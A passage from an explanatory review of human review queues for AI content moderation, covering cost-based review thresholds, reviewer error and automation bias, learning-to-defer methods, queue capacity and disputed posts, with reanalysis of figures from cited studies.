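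Comparing versions of a post, as in the study of mixed Tamil and English, might help here. If the model allows a post with odd spellings but flags it after a program corrects them, the disagreement is a good reason to have a person review it. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues say they didn't design their study to test deliberate attacks, so we don't know how well this works against someone trying to evade the check. Someone who knows about it can look for a wording that passes in both versions.

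## When errors have different costs

So far, we have assumed that reviews are free and that every error counts the same, whether the model removed a harmless joke or left up a threat. But a real platform pays its reviewers, and some mistakes do far more damage than others. Once the platform puts a price on reviews and on each kind of mistake, it can work out which posts are worth reviewing. These may not be the posts the model is least sure about.

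### When a review pays for itself

Suppose that a review costs c, that a wrong decision costs L, and that the model has a probability r of being wrong about a post. If reviewers are always right (the next section drops this assumption), reviewing the post costs c, and accepting the model's decision costs r × L on average. The review therefore pays when

r × L > c, or r > c / L

*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) describes this as the standard cost-loss model. In its example, an answer has a 30% chance of being faulty, so a review is worthwhile if it costs 20% as much as a fault, but not if it costs 40% as much.

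In the thousand-post example, the model makes 200 errors and people review 300 posts. Let an error cost 1 and a review 0.3.

| How the 300 posts are chosen | Cost of reviews | Cost of remaining errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review at all | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Lottery | 90 | 140 | 230 |
| Confidence | 90 | 80 | 170 |
| Perfect ordering | 90 | 0 | 90 |

Reviews break even when 30% of them find an error. Random reviews find an error only 20% of the time, so each one loses 0.1 on average, and the platform would be better off with no reviewers. Confidence-based reviews find an error 40% of the time and gain 0.1 each on average.

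A score can also beat random review and still cost more than no review. Suppose 300 reviews chosen by another score catch 75 errors, compared with 60 for random review. The total cost is 90 for the reviews plus 125 for the missed errors, or 215, compared with 200 for no review. This happens whenever the review efficiency is above the model's error rate but below c/L.

Even when a review queue is worthwhile on average, some of its reviews can cost more than they save. Suppose the first 100 confidence-based reviews find 60 errors, the next 100 find 38 and the last 100 find 22. The last group costs 30 and saves only 22, so stopping after 200 reviews would lower the total cost from 170 to 162. The platform should stop when the next decision's chance of being wrong falls to 30%. Andersen and Maalej's rule would continue until that chance fell to 20%, the model's error rate.

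The platform needs an actual probability of error to apply the break-even rule to a single post. Calibration therefore matters when the platform uses costs to set the queue's size, although it made no difference when the size was fixed.

### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

Now let p be the probability that a post is harmful. Leaving it up costs p × C_miss on average, and removing it costs (1 − p) × C_false alarm. The two are equal at

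threshold = C_false alarm / (C_miss + C_false alarm)

If a miss costs 5 and a false alarm costs 1, the threshold is 1/6, or 16.7%. The model should remove posts above the threshold and leave up posts below it. The table shows the expected loss from the better automatic action and how much a review costing 0.5 would save.

| Chance the post is harmful | Cost of leaving it up | Cost of removing it | Expected loss | Saving from a review |
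|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.10 | −0.40 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 16.7% | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 30% | 1.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 90% | 4.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.40 |

The most valuable posts to review are those near 16.7%. At 50% the model is as unsure as it can be, but a review saves nothing, because removing the post costs only 0.5 on average. The removal is wrong half the time, but it is a cheap kind of error. Leaving up a post at 16.7% is wrong only one time in six, but each mistake costs five times as much. (Starting with the most toxic-looking posts would be worse still under these costs, since a review at 99% saves almost nothing.)

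When reviewers are limited, it is best to send them the cases with the highest expected loss first. Estienne and colleagues point out more generally that choices based on an uncertainty score may not be the best ones unless the score matches the costs of the decision. The usual confidence score, the probability of the chosen option, matches them only when every error costs the same.

This order assumes that the model's automatic decisions already use the 16.7% threshold. If the platform still removes posts only above 50%, a post at 49% stays up at an expected cost of 2.45, and the posts most worth reviewing are those just below 50%. But the platform could avoid most of that cost without any human review by lowering the threshold.

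Costs can also differ by type of content. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) applies the break-even rule to the fields of scanned documents and concludes that no single confidence threshold is generally best when errors in different fields have different consequences. The same should hold for moderation. If a review costs 0.5 and missing a threat costs 50, a post that the model would leave up deserves review when the chance of harm is above 1%. For a mild insult with a miss cost of 1, that threshold rises to 50%.

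### A better ranking that cost more

In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) tested these ideas outside moderation. Their model predicted whether the Columbia River would be warmer than 18°C, a temperature that can harm salmon, on each of 1,208 days. They set illustrative costs of 100 for a missed warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a review, and in the main comparison they assumed that reviewers made no mistakes.

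One hand-made review rule sent 74.8% of days to review and caught 93.2% of the model's errors, compared with the 74.8% expected from random review. Yet its cost was 1.244 per day, more than the 1.0 for reviewing every day. We calculate that the rule let through about six errors, all missed warm days, which alone added about 0.5 per day.

Much of the possible saving didn't require reviewers. Without review, the model's original decisions would have cost about 2.6 per day (we calculated this from a saving that Yu and colleagues report). Adjusting the model's decision threshold to suit the costs reduced this to 0.596. Tests of a review queue should therefore compare it with automation that uses a threshold adjusted for costs, which is harder to beat than automation with a 50% threshold.

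Yu and colleagues also trained a second model to predict errors. It ranked errors slightly better than ordinary confidence, with an AUROC of 0.889 against 0.869, but its review policy cost more, at 0.567 per day against 0.416. At this cost of a miss, a prediction that the river is cool enough should be reviewed if it has more than a 1% chance of being wrong. The second model had to learn which predictions exceeded that threshold from 1,195 examples, only about 98 of them errors. It sent 44.0% of days to review, compared with 31.0% for ordinary confidence. When Yu and colleagues lowered the cost of a miss to 5, the second model's policy cost slightly more than using the original model without review (0.275 per day against 0.268).

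### An audit of 142,658 comments

*Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) contains the largest test of unequal error costs in moderation. It uses 142,658 comments from Civil Comments, a dataset that records what fraction of raters called each comment toxic. Yadav oversampled comments on which raters were divided. The model was an unnamed commercial product of the same type as Jev and Laya.

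Yadav used the costs from the example above, of 5 for a miss, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a review, and estimated the chance that a comment was toxic as the fraction of raters who said it was. Yadav measured the area under the curve of cost against coverage for each way of choosing comments for review, where a lower area is better. We added the last column, which shows the share of the gap between random and perfect ordering that each method closes.

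| Comments reviewed first | Cost area | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect ordering | 0.417 | 100% |
| Model's own probability nearest 50% | 0.504 | 33% |
| Recalibrated probability nearest 16.7% | 0.504 | 33% |
| Highest expected loss, using recalibrated probabilities | 0.505 | 32% |
| Most spread over sub-questions (explained below) | 0.542 | 3% |
| Random | 0.546 | 0% |
| Recalibrated probability nearest 50% | 0.554 | −6% |

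Sending reviewers the comments whose original model probabilities were nearest 50% worked as well as the methods designed around the costs of errors. After Yadav corrected the probabilities, the same rule did worse than choosing comments at random. This seems surprising, since better probabilities should improve the selection.

This happened because the model greatly overestimated toxicity. When it gave a comment a 97% probability of being toxic, only about 49% of raters on average had called it toxic. When it gave 50%, the corrected probability was 24%, fairly close to the 16.7% threshold. Its inflated probabilities therefore happened to cancel out the mistake of targeting 50% instead of 16.7% for review. Removing a comment at 24% has an expected cost of 0.76, so a review saves 0.26. Correcting the probabilities moved comments at 49% to the front of the queue, where removal has an expected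 cost of 0.51 and a review saves almost nothing.

(Yadav used isotonic regression, which never reverses the order of the scores it adjusts. But here it adjusted the probability of toxicity, and the queue depended on the distance between that probability and 50%. Moving all the probabilities down can change which ones are closest to 50%.)

Native confidence therefore worked by luck, as Yadav acknowledges, and might not work with a different model or different costs. Someone with calibrated probabilities should order comments by expected loss instead. Native confidence closes only a third of the gap to the perfect ordering, so Yadav's description of it as close seems generous. Ordering by expected loss did no better, so the remaining problem is probably that the model's probabilities aren't informative enough about individual comments.

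Yadav repeated the comparison between native confidence and sub-question spread with 15 combinations of costs. Native confidence did better in all 12 where a miss cost at least three times as much as a false alarm, and spread did better in the three where a miss cost only twice as much. The 15 combinations amount to five separate tests, because both methods send the same number of comments to review at any given coverage, so the cost of a review can't affect which does better.

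A more basic weakness is that the calculation treats the fraction of raters who call a comment toxic as the probability that it is toxic. If half the raters call a comment toxic, removing it counts as an error half the time. But the raters may disagree about the rule itself, in which case no further checking would show who was right. Yadav describes the results as expected policy costs under this group of raters, not as rates of factual error.

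### Comments that people disagree about

A platform might want people to decide disputed posts even when these costs don't justify a review, because the decision depends on values. Yadav also used AUROC to measure how well each score identified the quarter of comments on which raters disagreed most, rather than how well it identified errors.

The order of the methods reversed, with native confidence at an AUROC of 0.46 and spread over sub-questions at 0.75. The model was often very confident about comments that divided raters. For example, one comment sarcastically thanked someone for showing that they had no functioning brain. The model gave it a 96% probability of being toxic, while 59% of raters called it toxic.

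To calculate the spread, Yadav asked the model six more questions about each comment: whether it was severely toxic, obscene, threatening, insulting, sexually explicit or an attack on someone's identity. The score is the average entropy of the six answers, so it is high when several of them are close to 50%. A comment can look clearly toxic overall and still be borderline on most of the six kinds of toxicity, and people seem to disagree about such comments. Because the score seems to track disagreement, it did little to reduce costs. Disagreement is highest when half the raters call a comment toxic, and reviewing those comments saves nothing.

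The choice of sub-questions mattered a great deal. Yadav also asked about sarcasm, coded language and whether the comment targeted a person, and the spread over those three answers had an AUROC of only 0.52. Each of the 20 possible sets of three from the original six questions did better, with an average of 0.724, so the low score wasn't due to using only three questions.

The advantage of spread did not hold up everywhere:

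- On 7,599 comments from Measuring Hate Speech, a different collection, its AUROC fell to 0.52, although the model still classified the comments well. Yadav attributes this to the move from toxicity to hate speech, which the six questions don't fit.
- On a balanced set of 435 Civil Comments, spread was only slightly better than native confidence, at 0.607 against 0.562.
- For Perspective, Google's specialised toxicity classifier, native confidence was already better at finding disagreement, at 0.748 against 0.681 for spread.

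Another method has done better on Measuring Hate Speech. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, prompted GPT-5.4-Nano to judge 1,000 items from five points of view, such as preventing harm and protecting free expression. They compared the five verdicts and the similarity of the written reasons. Similar reasons with different verdicts suggested a dispute about values rather than about what the post meant. A score combining both measures identified the items with the most human disagreement with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.66 for the split in verdicts alone and 0.61 for one agent's stated confidence. The method requires five runs per post, and the study didn't test whether it finds errors or lowers costs.

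Disagreement is also too common to serve as a simple rule for review. Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, studied 9,553 Instagram comments that most annotators considered cyberbullying. All five annotators chose the same severity for only 4.1% of them, so reviewing every disputed comment would mean reviewing nearly all of them. Bisharat and colleagues write that it is unclear whether disagreement is a better signal than model uncertainty for choosing what moderators review. Yadav's results suggest that the answer depends on the purpose of the review queue. A platform that wants both to limit the harm from errors and to have people judge disputed posts may need a separate queue for each.

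### A trained error predictor

Bachar and colleagues put prices on reviews and errors directly into their moderation system. Each language model answered a policy question with a number, where 0 meant no, 1 meant yes, 2 meant that the evidence was inconclusive and 3 meant that the policy didn't settle the case. A second model then estimated the chance that the answer was right from three kinds of information:

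- the probabilities of the possible answers, including the top probability, the entropy and the margin between the top two
- the confidence the language model stated, both as a number and as one of five levels from very low to very high
- whether it had answered 2 or 3

The second model was a ridge regression, a weighted sum of these features with a penalty on large weights. Bachar and colleagues left out features based on written reasoning because asking for reasoning made the models overconfident.

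On English texts from OpenAI's moderation dataset, the trained predictor had a higher error-detection AUROC than the best simple score for all seven language models. The AUROC rose from 0.836 to 0.935 for gpt-4o-mini, but only from 0.905 to 0.906 for gpt-4o. On short videos in 12 languages, it rose for three of nine models and fell for six. The largest fall, for gemini-2.5-flash-lite, was from 0.752 to 0.683. Each video test had only 45 errors, so many of these differences could be due to chance.

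The paper's main claim is that the trained predictor would save money. On the text test, the paper reports a cost of $38 with the predictor, compared with $127 for trusting every gpt-4o-mini decision and $132 for using the best simple score. These savings depend on a cost formula that appears to contain a mistake.

### Checking the savings

Bachar and colleagues estimated the cost of a review from reviewers' time and pay, and the cost of an error from the business lost when customers leave. A review came to about 0.64 of an error. Their printed formula, with L for the cost of an error and c for the cost of a review, is

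printed cost = L × missed errors + (c − L) × caught errors + c × needless reviews

Ordinary accounting would charge for missed errors and for reviews:

plain cost = L × missed errors + c × all reviews

Catching an error lowers the cost by L because the error is no longer counted as missed. The printed formula subtracts that saving a second time, so its cost is too low by L × the number of caught errors.

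The paper describes its cost as relative to trusting every decision. A relative cost could correctly subtract L for each caught error, but it would add nothing for missed errors, because trusting every decision lets those through too. The relative cost of trusting every decision would also be zero, not $127.

The reported figures show that this is more than a typing error. The extended version of the paper gives 150 errors in each text test, and trusting everything costs $127, so an error costs about $0.85 and a review about $0.54. With the top probability, gpt-4o's queue contained 275 decisions, and the paper reports a total cost of $74. The reviews alone would cost about $149. Under plain accounting, the total could be $74 only if the queue caught about 239 errors, but there were only 150.

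We can recover the plain cost from the published numbers. Adding the cost of trusting everything to the printed cost cancels the extra credit and counts each missed error twice. Adding the review bill again then gives exactly twice the plain cost, so

plain cost = (cost of trusting everything + review bill + printed cost) / 2

The table applies this to the trained predictor on the text tests. It uses the 135 errors given in the conference version of the paper. With that count, an error costs $0.94 and a review $0.60, close to the values implied by the video tests. We calculated the last four columns ourselves. The random column assumes the same number of reviews and an error rate of 15%.

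| Model | Reviews | Reported cost | Errors caught | Review efficiency | Plain cost | Plain cost, random review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 148 | $38 | 95 | 64% | $127 | $195 |
| gemini-2.0-flash-lite | 162 | $41 | 98 | 60% | $133 | $202 |
| gpt-4o | 151 | $51 | 89 | 59% | $134 | $197 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 212 | $45 | 111 | 53% | $150 | $225 |
| Qwen3-14B | 205 | $56 | 103 | 50% | $153 | $221 |
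| gemini-2.0-flash-001 | 238 | $69 | 107 | 45% | $170 | $237 |
| gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 227 | $77 | 99 | 44% | $170 | $232 |

The predictor is far better than random review for every model. But at these prices, a review has to find an error 64% of the time to pay for itself. Only gpt-4o-mini's queue reaches that rate, and it breaks even with the $127 cost of having no reviewers, while the other six queues lose money. On the videos, the same calculation gives plain costs of about $42 to $64, compared with $42 for having no reviewers.

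As a rough check on these numbers, the paper's F1 scores imply that gpt-4o's queue caught about 89 errors, as in the table. For gpt-4o-mini they imply about 100 instead of 95, which would put its plain cost at $122. Using 150 errors instead of 135 would put it at about $123. So gpt-4o-mini's queue may save a few dollars, but far less than the $89 the paper reports.

The predictor still usually beats the simple scores on the text tests. For gpt-4o-mini, it lowers the plain cost from $229 to $127, a 45% saving instead of the reported 71%. Qwen3-14B is an exception. The paper reports that the predictor cut its cost from $98 to $56, but we calculate that the cost rose from about $137 with the simple scores to $153 with the predictor, because the predictor sent many more decisions to review.

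The formula may have made the queues too long, because the researchers used it to choose the threshold for review. It credits each caught error twice, so a review looks worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 32%, although the true break-even point is 64%. If each caught error were counted once, a calibrated score would send a decision to review only if its chance of being right was below 36%. That is near the bottom of the range they searched, 35% to 70%. The same predictor might save money with a shorter queue.

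The extended paper also tests other cost ratios, but those results are inconclusive. It reports keeping the threshold and the counts fixed, in which case a higher review cost can only raise the total cost. Yet gpt-4o-mini's reported total falls from 78 to 38 as the cost of a review rises from 0.4 to 0.64 times the cost of an error, then rises to 178 at 0.9.

Whether review saves money on these queues also depends heavily on the cost of an error, which is probably the least certain number in the calculation. If an error cost $1.50 instead of $0.94 and a review still cost $0.60, review would save money on all seven text queues, even with the same scores and the same decisions sent to review.

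## What happens when the reviewer can be wrong

So far, we have assumed that reviewers correct every error that reaches them. Real reviewers miss some of the model's errors and overturn some of its correct decisions. They may do both more often in a confidence-based queue than in a random one, because posts that are hard for a model to judge can also be hard for people.

### Adding the reviewers' errors

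With fallible reviewers, system error has two parts:

system error = coverage × selective risk + review fraction × h

Here h is the reviewers' error rate on the posts they review, which can differ a lot from their error rate on posts in general. With e for the model's error rate, q for the review fraction and p for review efficiency, the model's remaining errors are e − q × p and the reviewers add q × h, so

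system error = e − q × (p − h)

The identity that Kivlichan and colleagues derived is the case where h is zero. Review lowers system error only if the reviewers are wrong less often than the model on the posts they receive. The same is true of a single post. If the model has a 40% chance of being wrong about it and the reviewer has a 50% chance, review makes things worse, even if this is the model's least confident decision. (If reviews cost money, the gap between the two chances also has to cover that cost.)

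Suppose that reviewers of the thousand posts err on 10% of randomly chosen posts but on 30% of low-confidence ones.

| How the 300 posts are chosen | Model errors left | Reviewer errors | Total | System error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review at all | 200 | 0 | 200 | 20% |
| Lottery | 140 | 30 | 170 | 17% |
| Confidence | 80 | 90 | 170 | 17% |

With perfect reviewers, the confidence score beat random review by six points, but now both give 17%. The score still ranks the model's errors as well as before, so a tester who measured only selective risk or review efficiency would report a clear win over random review, even though the platform's users saw no benefit.

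In general, confidence-based review beats random review of the same size only if

p − e > h (confidence queue) − h (random queue)

In other words, model errors among the reviewed posts have to increase by more than reviewer errors do. Here both increase by 20 percentage points.

A shorter review queue would leave fewer errors. In the earlier cost example, the first 100 reviews covered 60 model errors, the next 100 covered 38 and the last 100 covered 22. If reviewers err on 30% of each group, the first 100 reviews remove a net 30 errors and the next 100 remove eight, but the last 100 add eight. Stopping after 200 reviews leaves 162 errors, compared with 180 after 200 random reviews. Selecting cases by confidence therefore beats random selection again, even though the confidence ranking hasn't changed.

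### A test with real ratings

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) measured the AI's and the humans' error rates on the same items. The task was fact-checking rather than moderation, but the routing was the same. The Google DeepMind team collected 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models, and careful raters labelled each one accurate or inaccurate. An AI rater that could search the web then judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence score was the agreement among the valid runs. 475 crowd workers also rated the sentences without help, and their majority vote counted as the human decision.

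| Accuracy | All 1,918 sentences | 280 with the lowest AI confidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI rater | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People, majority vote | 80.6% | 71.3% |

People's accuracy fell by only 9 points on the low-confidence sentences, while the AI's fell by 27. Using the human votes for those 280 sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues don't report a random baseline, but we can calculate one from the table. People were less accurate than the AI overall, so giving them 280 random sentences would have lowered accuracy to about 86.7%. Confidence-based review was therefore 2.6 points more accurate than random review. With perfect reviewers, the difference would have been 4.0 points, so human error reduced it by about a third.

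The 89.3% is probably slightly too high, because the researchers chose the confidence threshold from among those that gave the best accuracy on these same sentences.

### Telling reviewers what the model thinks

Reviewers' accuracy also depends on what the screen shows them. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, using photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. A model sorted the photographs by whether they contained an animal and deferred on about 1% of them. The researchers chose 80 of the deferred images so that the model was wrong on exactly half, and showed them to 198 people recruited online. Each person saw 20 images under each of four conditions.

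| Message with the image | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| "AI model deferred" | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 56.5% |
| Both | about 59% |

(We calculated the last two figures from the averages in the paper.) Telling people that the model had deferred helped them, perhaps because they expected a difficult image and concentrated harder. Showing them the model's prediction made them do worse, which is a case of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

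Compared with no message, seeing the model's prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points on images the model had got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on those it had got wrong. If those effects held elsewhere, showing the prediction would help only when the model was wrong on fewer than 37% of the reviewed items. The better a confidence score is at finding errors, the higher that percentage will be. In the thousand-post example, the model is wrong on 20% of the posts in the random queue and 40% of those in the confidence-based queue, so showing its predictions would improve the accuracy of random review by about two points and slightly reduce that of confidence-based review.

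The participants also tended to make the same mistakes as the model. Without seeing its prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the images it had classified correctly and on 50.5% of the others, which is no better than guessing. The model was right on 57.7% of all the images it deferred. If people did as well on those as on the 80 in the experiment, they would be right about 60% of the time, so human review would barely improve accuracy. The volunteers who originally labelled the collection were 96.1% accurate individually, but that figure covers all the photographs, most of which were much easier.

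Jain and colleagues tested other kinds of help on their low-confidence sentences, with about 72 people in each group. Showing the AI's verdict with its evidence and reasoning raised accuracy from 71.3% without help to about 85% where the AI was right, but significantly lowered it where the AI was wrong. Showing only the search results and quotations from web pages raised accuracy to 79.3% where the AI was right and did not lower it where the AI was wrong.

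With this kind of help, and again using a majority vote, people and AI together reached 91.3% accuracy. Some of the improvement over 89.3% may have come from practice, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. By a later round, raters without help had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set, and their combined accuracy with the AI was 90.3%. By then the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing people the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

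Sargeant and colleagues propose showing reviewers an uncertain verdict with a warning instead of hiding it. These results count against that proposal, because Bondi's participants did worse when they saw the prediction with the deferral message than when they saw the deferral message alone. But Sargeant and colleagues are right that hiding verdicts assumes people judge uncertain cases better on their own. A study of clinicians also shows that hiding verdicts can have its own effects.

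That study, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute breathing failure, based on real cases. Each clinician saw nine cases, the first three without AI. For the other six, an AI scored the likelihood of three possible causes. One group saw every score. The other saw "the model defers to you" in place of wrong scores and a few right ones. The table covers only the causes whose scores the system would hide.

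| | Correct treatment decisions | Needless treatments | Missed treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Score shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Score hidden, with message | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the scores brought needless treatments back to the level seen without AI, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without it. They may have taken the message as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, although they had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean that. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain some of the increase. If moderators reacted the same way, they would leave up more harmful posts.

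### Verdicts in moderation and labelling

*ComplLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to moderation. In it, 232 people recruited online judged whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic. The correct answer was the majority view of a large and varied pool of raters. Participants always saw the verdict of one demographic group of those raters, and some conversations came with extra help.

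| Extra help | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 46.0–53.9% |
| A model's prediction | 48.2% | 43.8–52.3% |
| Cues that the group's verdict had missed | 60.9% | 56.7–65.1% |

The prediction contained the most useful information, since people would have been more accurate if they had followed it. But it didn't help them, whereas short descriptions of what to look for in the conversation did. This fits the fact-checking result, where evidence was more useful than a verdict.

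*More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026) found less reason to worry. Its annotators labelled multimodal hate speech with hints from a model, then labelled 500 new items without them. They agreed with each other almost as much without hints (a kappa of 0.57) as with them (0.59). But annotators who follow the same wrong hint also agree with each other, and Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Bias in the Loop* that measuring agreement can therefore overstate the quality of labels.

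Their own experiment had 2,784 participants check an AI's readings of emissions figures in company reports. Some participants had to supply the right number whenever they marked a reading as wrong. This extra work led them to make fewer corrections and accept more wrong readings. Their overall accuracy may not have fallen, because people who change fewer answers also spoil fewer correct ones. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably, while bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. A moderation tool that asks for a written reason only when the reviewer overrules the model could therefore discourage reviewers from correcting the model's errors.

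These experiments show that the effect is real, but not how large it is among professional moderators.

### Learning to defer

A confidence score estimates only the model's chance of being wrong, but the benefit of a review also depends on the reviewer's chance of being wrong. Suppose the model has a 45% chance of being wrong about a post in an obscure dialect, and the available reviewers have a 50% chance. For a second post, which depends on a news story the model hasn't seen, the chances are 25% for the model and 5% for the reviewers. Ordering by confidence sends the dialect post to review first, even though reviewing it adds 0.05 errors on average and reviewing the news post would remove 0.20.

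Learning to defer trains a system to make this comparison. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of such methods, gives the quantity that training tries to reduce:

system loss = model's loss on the items it keeps + people's loss on the items it defers

Older abstention methods, starting with Chow's, assign the same fixed penalty to every item the model abstains on. When the reviewer can be wrong, the penalty for deferring an item is the expected harm from the reviewer deciding it incorrectly.

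According to Bondi and colleagues' summary of the early work, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) proposed selective deferral to improve both the accuracy and the fairness of a classifier. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) developed a loss for training one model that both predicts and defers. The loss is statistically consistent, meaning that with enough data and a flexible enough model, reducing it leads to the best combination of decisions and deferrals. Training directly on the system loss is difficult because each item is either sent to a person or not, so a small change in the model usually doesn't change the loss.

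The survey distinguishes between staged training, which fits the deferral rule after the classifier is trained, and joint training, which learns both together. A platform that already has a moderation model can use staged training to add a deferral rule. The advantage of joint training is that it can give less weight to posts that people handle well and more to the rest.

The training data must include the post, the correct decision and an ordinary reviewer's decision. Moderation records often treat the reviewer's decision as the correct one. Reviewers then have an error rate of zero by definition, and the system learns to defer wherever the model is likely to be wrong, just as a good confidence score would. To learn about reviewers' mistakes, the platform needs a second, more careful judgment on posts they have already decided.

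The reviewers' decisions should also come from the same working conditions as the live queue. Bondi and colleagues point out that these systems often learn from old labels made by people who didn't know they would be working with a model. Their experiment and the clinicians' results show that people may decide differently after a model defers to them. Reviewers also change over time. The fact-checkers improved by more than seven points between rounds, so a deferral rule based on their early work would have been out of date.

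### Limited capacity and delay

A queue of 300 posts also takes time to clear, and harmful posts can spread while they wait. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook's figures for 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts per reviewer. They modelled moderation as a queue in which the system makes three decisions:

- whether to keep a new post up or take it down for now
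- whether to send it to review
- which waiting post a reviewer should see next

A wrong decision does damage until it is reversed or the post reaches the end of its lifetime, when people stop viewing it. A review after that prevents no damage.

Fixed thresholds, the usual approach, work poorly when the number of posts or reviewers fluctuates. In a busy hour, too many posts fall between the thresholds and the queue grows. Reviewers may run out of work in a quiet hour while errors outside the thresholds go unchecked. Lykouris and Weng's rule instead sends a post to review if the damage expected over its lifetime without a review, multiplied by a weight, is larger than the number of similar posts already waiting. The same post might therefore go to a reviewer when the queue is short but not when it is long.

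Their estimate of damage also depends on how much posts of the same type vary. Suppose half the posts of one type do harm of 0.1 and the other half have a benefit of 0.1. Keeping them all is exactly as good as removing them all, and either decision loses only 0.05 per post on average compared with judging each post correctly. In another type, 90% of posts have a benefit of 1 and 10% do harm of 5. Keeping them all is clearly better than removing them all, but it still loses 0.5 per post on average, so reviewing these posts is ten times as valuable.

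Lykouris and Weng proved that relying only on the AI or only on reviewers can produce an average excess loss that grows in proportion to the longest post lifetime. With their rule, the loss grows at most with the square root of that lifetime, so the bound rises only tenfold if posts stay relevant for 100 times as long. Their model accounts for late reviews, but it assumes that reviewers always find the right answer.

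Difficult posts also take longer to review. Davidson (2025), in *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty*, had 1,854 people choose which of two invented social media posts was more likely to break a hate-speech policy. They took about 31% longer when both posts contained the same slur, because they had to weigh other details. Six reasoning models wrote chains of reasoning that were 51% to 306% longer for those pairs. Human response time and the length of the models' reasoning were weakly correlated for individual decisions (0.15 to 0.19) but strongly correlated when averaged over each combination of slurs (0.85 to 0.93). The study measured effort rather than mistakes, but it suggests that people and models find the same kinds of cases difficult.

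A fair comparison with random review should therefore hold reviewers' hours constant, not just the number of posts. If low-confidence posts took 31% longer to review, a team with time for 300 random posts could review only about 229 low-confidence ones. With perfect reviewers, those 229 reviews would catch about 104 errors instead of 120, still well above the 60 that random review would catch.

Pushing reviewers to work faster could raise their error rate. *Power Echoes* (2026) cites earlier research in which heavy workloads impaired moderators' attention and judgment, and notes that moderators may focus on some kinds of content and become less sensitive to others. It gives no figures for how error rates rise with the length of a shift. But in the thousand-post example, if tiredness raised reviewers' error rate on low-confidence posts from 30% to just 40%, the 300 reviews would remove no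 errors.

Some platforms may have too few reviewers. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulated a queue that ranked tweets by how hateful a model judged them and how much attention they received in their first ten minutes. For German, about 1,000 moderators could prevent a large share of people's exposure to hateful tweets, while Arabic needed at least ten times as many for a similar result. Reported staffing was too low to achieve high moderation rates. Unlike a ranking based only on confidence, this one also accounts for attention, which matters because an uncertain decision about a post that nobody reads may not be worth a reviewer's time.

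### Posts without an agreed answer

A reviewer's error rate makes sense only if there is a correct decision. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied 4.3 million moderation actions recorded over five years in 24 Reddit communities. About one in seven belonged to a case in which at least two moderators had made opposite decisions. The communities had chosen to publish their records and were mostly political or controversial, so the share may be lower elsewhere.

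Some of these disputes came from automation errors. In one, a keyword filter removed a comment because its writer joked about being a "europoor", and a person restored it. Others were disagreements between people, and those were hard for language models too. The best of six models, Llama 70B, had an F1 score of 0.61 on cases that human moderators had settled without dispute, 0.59 where people had disagreed with a bot, and 0.51 where they had disagreed with each other. Guessing would score about 0.5. The "correct" answer was whatever the last moderator had done, so in a dispute between two people it depended on who acted last.

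*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found a similar limit in HateXplain, a collection of posts that annotators labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. None of three ways of training a model, including one that learned each annotator's views separately, improved accuracy on posts at the boundary between hateful and offensive. One of the models did become suitably uncertain about these posts, so a confidence-based queue would send them to people. But people had already disagreed about them, usually despite noticing much the same things. In 73% of the pairs of annotators who chose different labels, both had highlighted largely the same words.

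Treating the majority view as correct can make reviewers look careless when they aren't. Suppose two-thirds of qualified reviewers would remove a certain post and one-third would keep it. A randomly chosen reviewer would then be marked wrong a third of the time without overlooking anything. Such disagreements could account for most of the 30% error rate in the thousand-post example, in which case better training or more time per post would do little to reduce it.

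Having several people review the same post helps with ordinary mistakes. If three reviewers err independently on 30% of posts, their majority errs on about 22%. Using the 300 reviews to get three opinions on each of the 100 posts the model is least confident about would then leave about 162 errors, compared with 170 when one person reviews each of 300 posts. But people's errors are rarely independent. In the fact-checking study, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time. If their errors were independent, a majority of five would be right about 90% of the time. The actual majority vote, averaging 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right on 80.6% of sentences.

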